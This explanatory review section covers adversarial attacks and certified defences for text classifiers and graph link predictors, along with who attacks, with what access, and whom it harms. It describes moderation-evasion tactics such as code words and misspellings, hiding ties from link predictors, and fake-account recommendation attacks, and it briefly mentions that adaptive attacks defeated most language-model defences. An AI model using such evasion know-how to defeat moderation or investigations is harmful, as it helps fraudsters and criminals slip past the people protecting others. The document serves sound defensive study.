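### Bounding every synonym at once

Detectors and training methods can fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer on a given input.

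For word swaps, the set is usually every sentence an attacker can make with a fixed list of synonyms. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) allow up to eight neighbours for each word, which gives far too many versions to test one by one. Interval bound propagation covers them all in one calculation. It draws a box around the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, and calculates the lowest and highest values that any point in the box could produce at each layer of the model.

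The three embeddings from the HotFlip example illustrate this. "Good" was (0.9, 0.1), "fine" was (1.2, −0.3) and "decent" was (0.5, −0.3). The smallest box containing all three runs from 0.5 to 1.2 in the first number and from −0.3 to 0.1 in the second. Suppose a model calculates the score $e_1 - 2e_2$ and labels a text positive if it is above zero. The lowest possible score in the box is $0.5 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so no choice among the three words can make the label negative.

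The actual scores are 0.7 for "good", 1.8 for "fine" and 1.1 for "decent", so the bound of 0.3 is lower than it needs to be. The bound comes from a corner of the box, (0.5, 0.1), where there is no word. If the model required a score above 0.5, all three words would still get the positive label, but the calculation could no longer prove it. This gap tends to grow from layer to layer, so developers usually have to train a model specifically to keep the boxes small. In tests by Bouri and colleagues, a convolutional network trained this way was 81.7% accurate on unaltered film reviews, compared with 89.7% for ordinary training.

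### S-GBT

Bouri and colleagues propose limiting how fast the model's output can change. An earlier method, GBM, calculates an upper bound $M_j$ on the output's slope with respect to each input number $j$. S-GBT adds an upper bound $T_{jk}$ on the curvature, which is how fast the slopes themselves can change. If an attack changes the input by $\delta$, then

$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

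Training adds both sets of bounds to the loss, so the model learns to keep them small.

This formula doesn't support the paper's claim that the curvature term gives a tighter guarantee. $M_j$ already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound on its own, and the second can only increase it. For a single numerical input with a slope bound of 0.4, a curvature bound of 0.6 and a change of 0.5, the first term limits the change in output to 0.2, while the full formula allows 0.275. The curvature bound would help if the first term used the actual slope at $x$, which may be much smaller than the largest slope anywhere. The extra penalty may still make a model more robust, but experiments would have to show that.

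The experiments measure accuracy under three word-swapping attacks, although the abstract reports an improvement of up to 23.4% in "certified robust accuracy". This isn't certified accuracy, because an attack that fails doesn't prove that no other choice of synonyms would succeed.

Bouri and colleagues also measure accuracy under attack only on texts that the model classified correctly beforehand, so mistakes on normal texts don't lower a model's score. The table shows their results for a convolutional network on film reviews, under an attack called PWWS that replaces words one at a time with WordNet synonyms. The last column is the product of the other two and estimates the share of all reviews that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. ATFL and ASCC are forms of adversarial training.

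| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack, if correct before | Correct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| ATFL | 85.0% | 63.6% | 54% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 63% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 62% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 69% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 64% |

All five defences do far better than ordinary training, but the older GBM scores higher than S-GBT. On a dataset of questions sorted by topic, the same calculation puts S-GBT ahead by 56% to 48%, and S-GBT also leads on both datasets when the model is an LSTM. Even these comparisons may overstate S-GBT's relative performance. Every other method's accuracy is lower under attack than without one, as expected if the figures under attack were shares of all texts. In that case, GBM would be ahead on both datasets.

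### Certifying networks by majority vote

Randomised smoothing can certify a model without looking inside it. It makes many random variations $\phi(G)$ of a network $G$, runs the model $f$ on each and returns the most common answer:

$$g(G) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big[f(\phi(G)) = c\big].$$

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, published in 2020, notes that randomized smoothing works with any classifier and on large models. When there are two possible answers, the certificate holds as long as the winning answer is guaranteed to keep more than half the votes.

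Ana and Ben share the friends C, D and E, and a simple predictor predicts "linked" if two people have at least one shared friend. In each random copy of the network, each link is dropped independently with probability 0.1. A shared friend remains visible only if both links survive, which happens with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. All three shared friends disappear in $0.19^3$, or 0.69%, of the copies, so 99.3% of the votes are for "linked".

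If Ana deletes one of her links, the random copies of her new network look exactly like the copies of the old one that had already lost that link by chance, which were one in ten. In the worst case, all the votes for "not linked" came from that tenth, where they would make up 6.9% of the total, so the majority is safe whichever link she deletes. If she deletes two links, only one copy in a hundred had already lost both, and the same votes could make up 69% of the total among those copies, so the guarantee covers only one deletion. In general, if the losing answer has a share $q$ of the votes and each copy drops each link with probability $d$, then $r$ deletions can raise that share to at most $q/d^r$.

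The guarantee is conservative, as it was with the box around the synonyms. If Ana deleted her links to C and D, E would still be visible in 81% of the copies and the vote would still be "linked". She would have to delete all three links to change the vote, but the certificate covers only one deletion.

Added links are harder to certify against. With the same noise, an added link appears in nine out of ten copies, and the old votes don't show what the model will predict when that link is present. Dropping 90% of the links would solve this, because each added link would then affect only a tenth of the copies. But Ana and Ben's shared friends would all disappear from 97% of the copies, so the vote would be "not linked" even without an attack, and the certificate would guarantee a wrong answer. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) notes that, in general, a certified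 radius doesn't reflect whether the prediction was correct.

That paper's noise removes each link with probability 0.4 and adds each absent one with probability 0.001. Even 0.001 is a high rate for a large, sparse network. The telephone network from the hiding experiments has about 31 billion unlinked pairs, so each copy would gain about 31 million false links, compared with 830,000 real ones. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) avoids this by only removing links.

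The vote also takes a lot of computing, because nobody can calculate the exact shares for a neural network. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* estimates them from 10,000 runs of the model, with a 5% risk that the certificate is wrong.

### What graph certificates cover

Most published graph certificates give the number of links that anyone can add or remove without changing a node's predicted class. Attackers can use these certificates too, since a node with a small certified number may be an easy target. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) builds an attack framework on them. *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certifies that limited changes to the links can't split a community or merge two communities.

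Certified defences don't seem to have been developed for link prediction. Chen, Kang and colleagues listed them as future work in 2021. The closest later example is *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025), which applies smoothing to knowledge graphs, where models predict missing facts such as which city is the capital of a country. It adds Gaussian noise, which suits continuous numerical inputs. The resulting type of guarantee covers numerical changes up to a certain size, but doesn't directly translate into a number of links that an attacker may add or delete.

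The example of Ana and Ben suggests that a single yes-or-no prediction could in principle be certified. A friend recommender is harder to certify because it shows only the highest-ranked people. A proof that Ben stays on Ana's list would also have to put an upper bound on how far an attacker could raise everyone else's score.

Every certificate also depends on its set of permitted changes. A proof about a list of synonyms doesn't cover a typo, an extra sentence or a synonym missing from the list, and Bouri and colleagues note that many certified defences unrealistically assume that the defender knows the attacker's list. The usual graph certificates cover changes to links among existing nodes, so they don't apply to fake accounts. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) certifies models against injected nodes, but a defender who wants both guarantees has to plan for both attacks. A larger set of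 permitted changes would cover more attacks, but it may include changes that should alter the answer.

### Attackers who know the defence

For a model without a certificate, the only evidence of robustness is that some attacks have failed. Each attack gives an upper limit on the model's robustness, and a weak attack sets that limit far too high. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

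Suppose an attacker can add one of two links. The first connects people with nothing in common and would raise the model's loss by 0.5. The second connects people with similar interests and would raise it by 0.4. An attacker who assumes the model is undefended adds the first link, Jaccard-GCN filters it out, and the defence appears to work perfectly. An attacker who knows about the filter adds the second link instead and loses only a fifth of the effect.

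Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences for graph neural networks and found that researchers had tested almost none of them against attacks designed for that specific defence. Before running any experiments, they chose seven, usually the most cited in each category, and designed an attack for each. Some defences were hard to attack with gradients. SVD-GCN, for example, reduces the adjacency matrix in a way that makes the gradients unstable, so during the search they replaced that step with a simpler formula that estimates how much of each added link would survive. When a defence had several parts, they could leave out one that slowed the search but offered little protection. They always tested the final attack on the complete defence.

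All seven defences were less robust than their creators had reported. Most were little or no better than an ordinary graph convolutional network, and some were worse. In two of the tests on a citation network, the adaptive attacks reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% and 9%.

These attackers knew everything about the model and the data, which is unlikely in practice, so some of the defences may still stop an attacker who knows less. The study also left out adversarial training. It tested only node classification, but a filter that removes links between dissimilar people would have the same weakness in link prediction, since an attacker could choose links between similar people.

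Hiding the gradient offers little protection either. Besides adversarial training, Chen, Wu and colleagues proposed training methods that shrink a model's gradients so that they give an attacker less guidance. But the greedy attack on SEAL doesn't use gradients, and an attacker could also develop an attack on an undefended substitute model and then use it on the defended one. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, image researchers had already learned this when seven of nine defences turned out to depend on obscured gradients and failed once attackers worked around them.

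Zhu and colleagues didn't test RTD-Guard against an adaptive attack. The version of ELECTRA it uses is public, so an attacker could run it on each candidate sentence and reject any substitute that it flags as suspicious. Zhu and colleagues also argue that attacked texts are fragile because attacks tend to stop as soon as the label changes. An attacker could instead continue until the label stayed wrong with any five words covered. Both changes would slow the attack and might force it to alter more of the text, but only an experiment could show by how much.

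The edit attacks of Tamber and colleagues are a stronger test because they use the defended model's scores to search for changes, and HotFlip also uses the model's gradients. This may partly explain why the reported success rates remain so high. In 2025, researchers similarly found that attacks adapted to each defence defeated most of the large language model defences they tested.

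## Who attacks, with what access, and who is harmed

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker had the model's parameters, its scores or a complete copy of the network. Outside the laboratory, attackers usually have less, and what they lack differs between images, networks and text.

| | Images | Social networks | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | The pixels of a file, or an object that a camera will photograph | Their own links, and those of accounts they create | Every character of their own message |
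| What must stay the same | What the picture shows | Whether the two people really are connected | The meaning, or at least the part the reader needs |
| Realistic knowledge | A similar public model | Their own friends and some friends of friends | Whether the message got through, sometimes a score |
| Does one change affect predictions about other people? | No, unless the image enters the training data | Yes | Rarely, except for documents that many people search |
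| Who bears the harm | People who rely on the classifier, such as a car's passengers | Investigators and victims of crime if a tie stays hidden; users if a false link is recommended | Readers of the spam, scam or abuse that gets through |

### What the attacker can reach

Someone who uploads a picture chooses every pixel, but the site may resize or compress the file before passing it to its model. Compression can easily change a pixel by more than the one or two brightness levels that many image attacks use. An attacker who alters a road sign has even less control, because the camera, the angle and the light also affect the pixels. In a talk, Hammel showed an altered picture of a stop sign that a model classified as a 50 speed limit sign with 99.9% confidence. In a smartphone photo of the picture, the model recognised the stop sign again, with 97.6% confidence. Larger stickers on a sign are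 less affected by these changes, but people are also more likely to notice them.

A text usually reaches the model much as its author wrote it, and an author whose message fails can reword it and try again. But the site running the model can see these attempts. TextFooler used 166 queries on average to change BERT's label for a one-sentence film review, and a site might well block an account that posted 166 nearly identical messages.

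Members of a social network can see their own friends and perhaps some of their friends' friends, while the site's operator can see the whole network. Lin and colleagues, whose attacks on SEAL use the whole network, accept that only the most sophisticated attackers would have this knowledge. They consider it more realistic to assume access to the model's parameters, because an attacker could train a substitute model and rely on its attacks transferring to the real one. But training a substitute also requires network data, and an outsider may have only a small part of the network.

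Members also need other people's consent to add friends. Waniek and colleagues cite an estimate that 55% of Facebook users accept requests from strangers. At that rate, someone who needed three new friends would have to send five or six requests on average, and couldn't choose which three people accepted.

Changing a link also affects other people. If Ana drops C to hide her tie with Ben, C no longer shares her as a friend with D, E and F. A site that counts common neighbours is then less likely to suggest those three people to C. Under resource allocation, the scores for D–E, D–F and E–F rise, because Ana now has three friends instead of four and contributes 1/3 to each pair instead of 1/4. None of these people agreed to the change, and they probably wouldn't notice it. When a spammer misspells a word, however, the filter still classifies everyone else's messages the same way until someone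 retrains it.

### Citizens, criminals and fraudsters

In link prediction, the person running the model may be the danger, whereas research on image attacks usually treats the attacker as the danger and the model's owner as the victim. Waniek and colleagues describe how an analyst could use link prediction to uncover someone's undisclosed friends, and then infer other private information from those friendships. If most of a person's contacts belong to a banned party, for example, the analyst may guess that the person does too. Waniek and colleagues warn that cybercriminals also use network analysis, so the threat doesn't come only from governments and companies.

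Suppose Ana is a journalist and Ben is her source inside a government office. If the government has the phone records of everyone in the city, a link predictor could point to Ben even if the two never call each other. Hiding the tie could keep Ben out of prison. But Ana can't edit the phone company's records, so she would have to avoid calling people who also know Ben.

A gang can use the same methods. Lin and colleagues give criminals who hide their links from investigators as one of their main examples, and the criminals' victims are harmed when the attack works. The journalist's case differs from the gang's in who is looking for the tie and what they will do with it, which can't be seen in the altered network.

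The choice of method affects bystanders in both cases. Open-triad creation moves other pairs up the ranking, and in a police investigation those pairs may include innocent people who then seem to be hiding something. Removing links to shared friends mostly avoids this and also works better in experiments, so a citizen who wants privacy without exposing anyone else has two reasons to prefer it.

The fraudster wants the model to predict a link that doesn't exist. Sammy, for example, wants the site to recommend him to an influencer. According to *Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, an influencer's follow can raise an account's advertising income. The paper argues that directing real users would take too much coordination, whereas many services sell fake accounts, comments and likes. If the attack works, the influencer may endorse a fraud, followers may trust it, and an honest account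 loses its place on the recommendation list. Sammy has no privacy interest to weigh against this harm.

A site can therefore act against Sammy by checking that accounts belong to real people, although strict identity checks would also endanger dissidents who need a pseudonym. Hidden ties are harder to deal with because a predictor that resists manipulation exposes the journalist's source as well as the gang. Limiting who may run link prediction, and on which records, would protect the source more reliably than a weakness in the model, which its owner might fix.

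Text attacks can have the same motive. An analyst can compare the vocabulary, grammar and spelling of an anonymous document with those of texts by known authors. In 2012, Narayanan and co-workers tried to identify which of 100,000 candidates had written a blog, and succeeded about a fifth of the time. A whistleblower, or someone who writes fake reviews under many names, can reword a text so that its meaning stays the same but a classifier attributes it to someone else. The reworded text is then an adversarial example. Neither writer is likely to know which method the analyst will use, so both have to hope that the rewording works against several.

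### Fake accounts on real platforms

Fake accounts are plentiful on Facebook. Meta (2026) reports that it acted against 692 million fake accounts there in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% and 5% of Facebook's daily active people in those quarters.

The totals in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* include personal profiles that represent a business or a pet, and exclude attempts that Meta blocks before an account exists. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* points out that a higher total may also mean stricter enforcement. According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*, the company found 99.90% of the accounts it removed in the fourth quarter before anyone reported them. The remaining 0.1% is about 1.1 million accounts, and the percentage excludes fake accounts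 that nobody found. The estimated share of daily users that are fake is a better measure of what remains on the site.

LinkedIn's figures are older, from 2023. *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn (Data)*, a blog post by the moderation company Besedo, reports that LinkedIn blocked or removed more than 121 million fake accounts that year. Of those, 428,000, or about 0.4%, reached users. The 121 million includes accounts blocked at registration, so it isn't comparable with Facebook's figure.

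Removing fake accounts would make an attack like SAVAGE less reliable. On Twitter data, SAVAGE used an average of 58 fake accounts per attack. If each account had an independent 95% chance of lasting until the site next updated its recommendations, all 58 would last only 5% of the time. The attacker could create spares, but the site may remove related accounts together. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and pages that promoted gift-card fraud, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). A few devices controlled a disproportionate number of these accounts, which helped show that they belonged to one network.

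The same report describes about 575,000 accounts that were created by script, mostly in Pakistan, and left almost unused. Meta believes the owners were letting them age so that they would look legitimate when scammers needed them. Ordinary classifiers have very little data on accounts with hardly any posts or connections. Signals such as their names revealed these accounts. A program had apparently generated the names in Hindi script without regard for the language, and one example consisted of two consonants, each repeated three times.

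These dormant accounts avoided detection by having no connections, and so produced no behavioural signals. An attack on a link predictor has to create links, so Sammy's helpers produce those signals once they start following people. An attacker would have to choose links that change the recommendation without making the accounts look suspicious. SAVAGE's penalties keep the numbers of accounts and links low, but they don't model a detector that uses behavioural signals.

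Fraudsters also have easier ways to find an audience. Meta removed about 5,000 Instagram accounts, mostly run from Uganda, that posed as charities and animal rescuers. Their distressing videos spread by themselves, so the accounts didn't need to follow or message many people. An Iranian influence operation described in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) is closer to Sammy's plan. Some of its accounts posed as experts, such as political scientists, and others amplified their posts. But Meta describes an effort to spread political messages and doesn't indicate that the operation calculated which links would change a recommendation.

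None of this documents an optimised attack on a working link predictor. Meta says that many fake accounts are used in spam campaigns to make money, which doesn't require IGA or SAVAGE. Researchers ran the link prediction attacks described earlier on stored networks, including the phone records that Waniek and colleagues used. Their results show that such attacks are possible under the conditions tested, but not how often anyone tries them on a real site.

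### Filters that meet altered text

Attackers have more opportunities to test text filters, and some filters have failed against very simple changes. In the test of Google's Perspective mentioned earlier, one extra letter was enough to disguise an insult. That test dates from 2017, so it doesn't show how well current commercial services work.

Social media users also invent spellings and code words to avoid moderation. Many write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide" because they expect filters to flag the usual words. They can't see the model's scores, but they can see whether a post stays up and copy wording that seems to work for others. Together, they carry out a slow black-box search. Unlike a TextFooler substitute, a code word doesn't need to be an existing synonym, because its readers learn what it means. The same word can appear in a post that encourages suicide and in one that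 asks for help, so banning it outright would harm some of the people the filter should protect.

Old attack methods can also keep working after a system is upgraded. Miao et al. (2023) tested a newer version of Google's phishing page detector, which produced more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. A page had to get past two classifiers to avoid a warning, and an evasion technique that other researchers had published against the previous version still worked against one of them.

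Some advertisers evade moderation without altering harmful content. The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026) reports that predators used harmless-looking advertisements that led to illegal material on other sites. A model that classifies such an advertisement as harmless may be right about its text and pictures, so this isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense. The moderation system still fails, because it also has to check where the advertisement leads. Meta has since improved its checks on those destinations and introduced a language model to look for suspicious advertisements.

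Stricter filters would catch more evasion, but their mistakes harm ordinary users. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. If precision has its usual meaning here, about one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook was a mistake. The error rate in Meta's reports for late 2025 looks much lower because it is a share of all content posted, not of enforcement actions. Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content posted in a quarter, but with hundreds of billions of posts, 0.1% would be hundreds of millions.

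### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The six authors include academics and people from industry.

When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in February 2023, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to check. Most of those pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others,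 the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

In their account of Facebook's spam system, an attack on a single model may not be enough, because a message has to get past several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made the difference. TextFooler, which needs a confidence score after every change, would get very little usable feedback.

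Query counts don't measure human effort. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who pays workers by the hour might prefer the method that took more queries and less time. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of human work. SAVAGE assigns a weight to each fake account and link, but these weights are settings in a formula and don't represent market prices.

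The evidence has gaps that favour Apruzzese and colleagues' conclusion that real attackers don't compute gradients. The detector was uncertain about all 9,000 pages, so the sample would not have included a page optimised to look clearly safe. An incident database also includes only attacks that someone noticed, and successful evasion may go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues admitted at the end of their presentation that they could not yet prove their conclusion.

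Later work on network intrusion detection, where a model looks for attacks in computer traffic, supports their view. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), outsiders don't have the detector's gradients and normally can't query it. Many traffic features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The paper describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as more practical.

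Lin and colleagues defend worst-case tests, even though few attackers know the whole network, because measuring what a perfectly informed attacker could do helps a defender find weaknesses before someone else does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker without gradients could make random changes, test the results and keep the best one. The gradient mainly directs the search to promising places, so a slower search may find the same weakness as a worst-case test if the attacker can query the system or has a good substitute for it.

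The slogan also applies to only some of the attacks described earlier. TextFooler and BERT-Attack don't compute gradients, and neither do people who write prompt injections. Ana needs only a list of shared friends and some arithmetic to lower her Jaccard score with Ben.

A worst-case success rate is therefore useful for finding faults but a poor forecast of how often attacks will occur. A developer with limited money has good reason to deal with old phishing tricks and misspellings before preparing for an attacker who has the model's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only less knowledgeable attackers, since such attackers are more common. On that view, some of the network defences that Mujkanovic and co-workers broke with full knowledge may still be worth using, as long as their owners don't expect them to stop every attacker.

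AI agents may make it easier to search for weaknesses by taking over work that used to need a person. In August 2026, Meta said it had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale, but warned that defenders' advantage was unlikely to last indefinitely. The Tribune reported that by October Meta was using its own agent to look for weaknesses in its defences.
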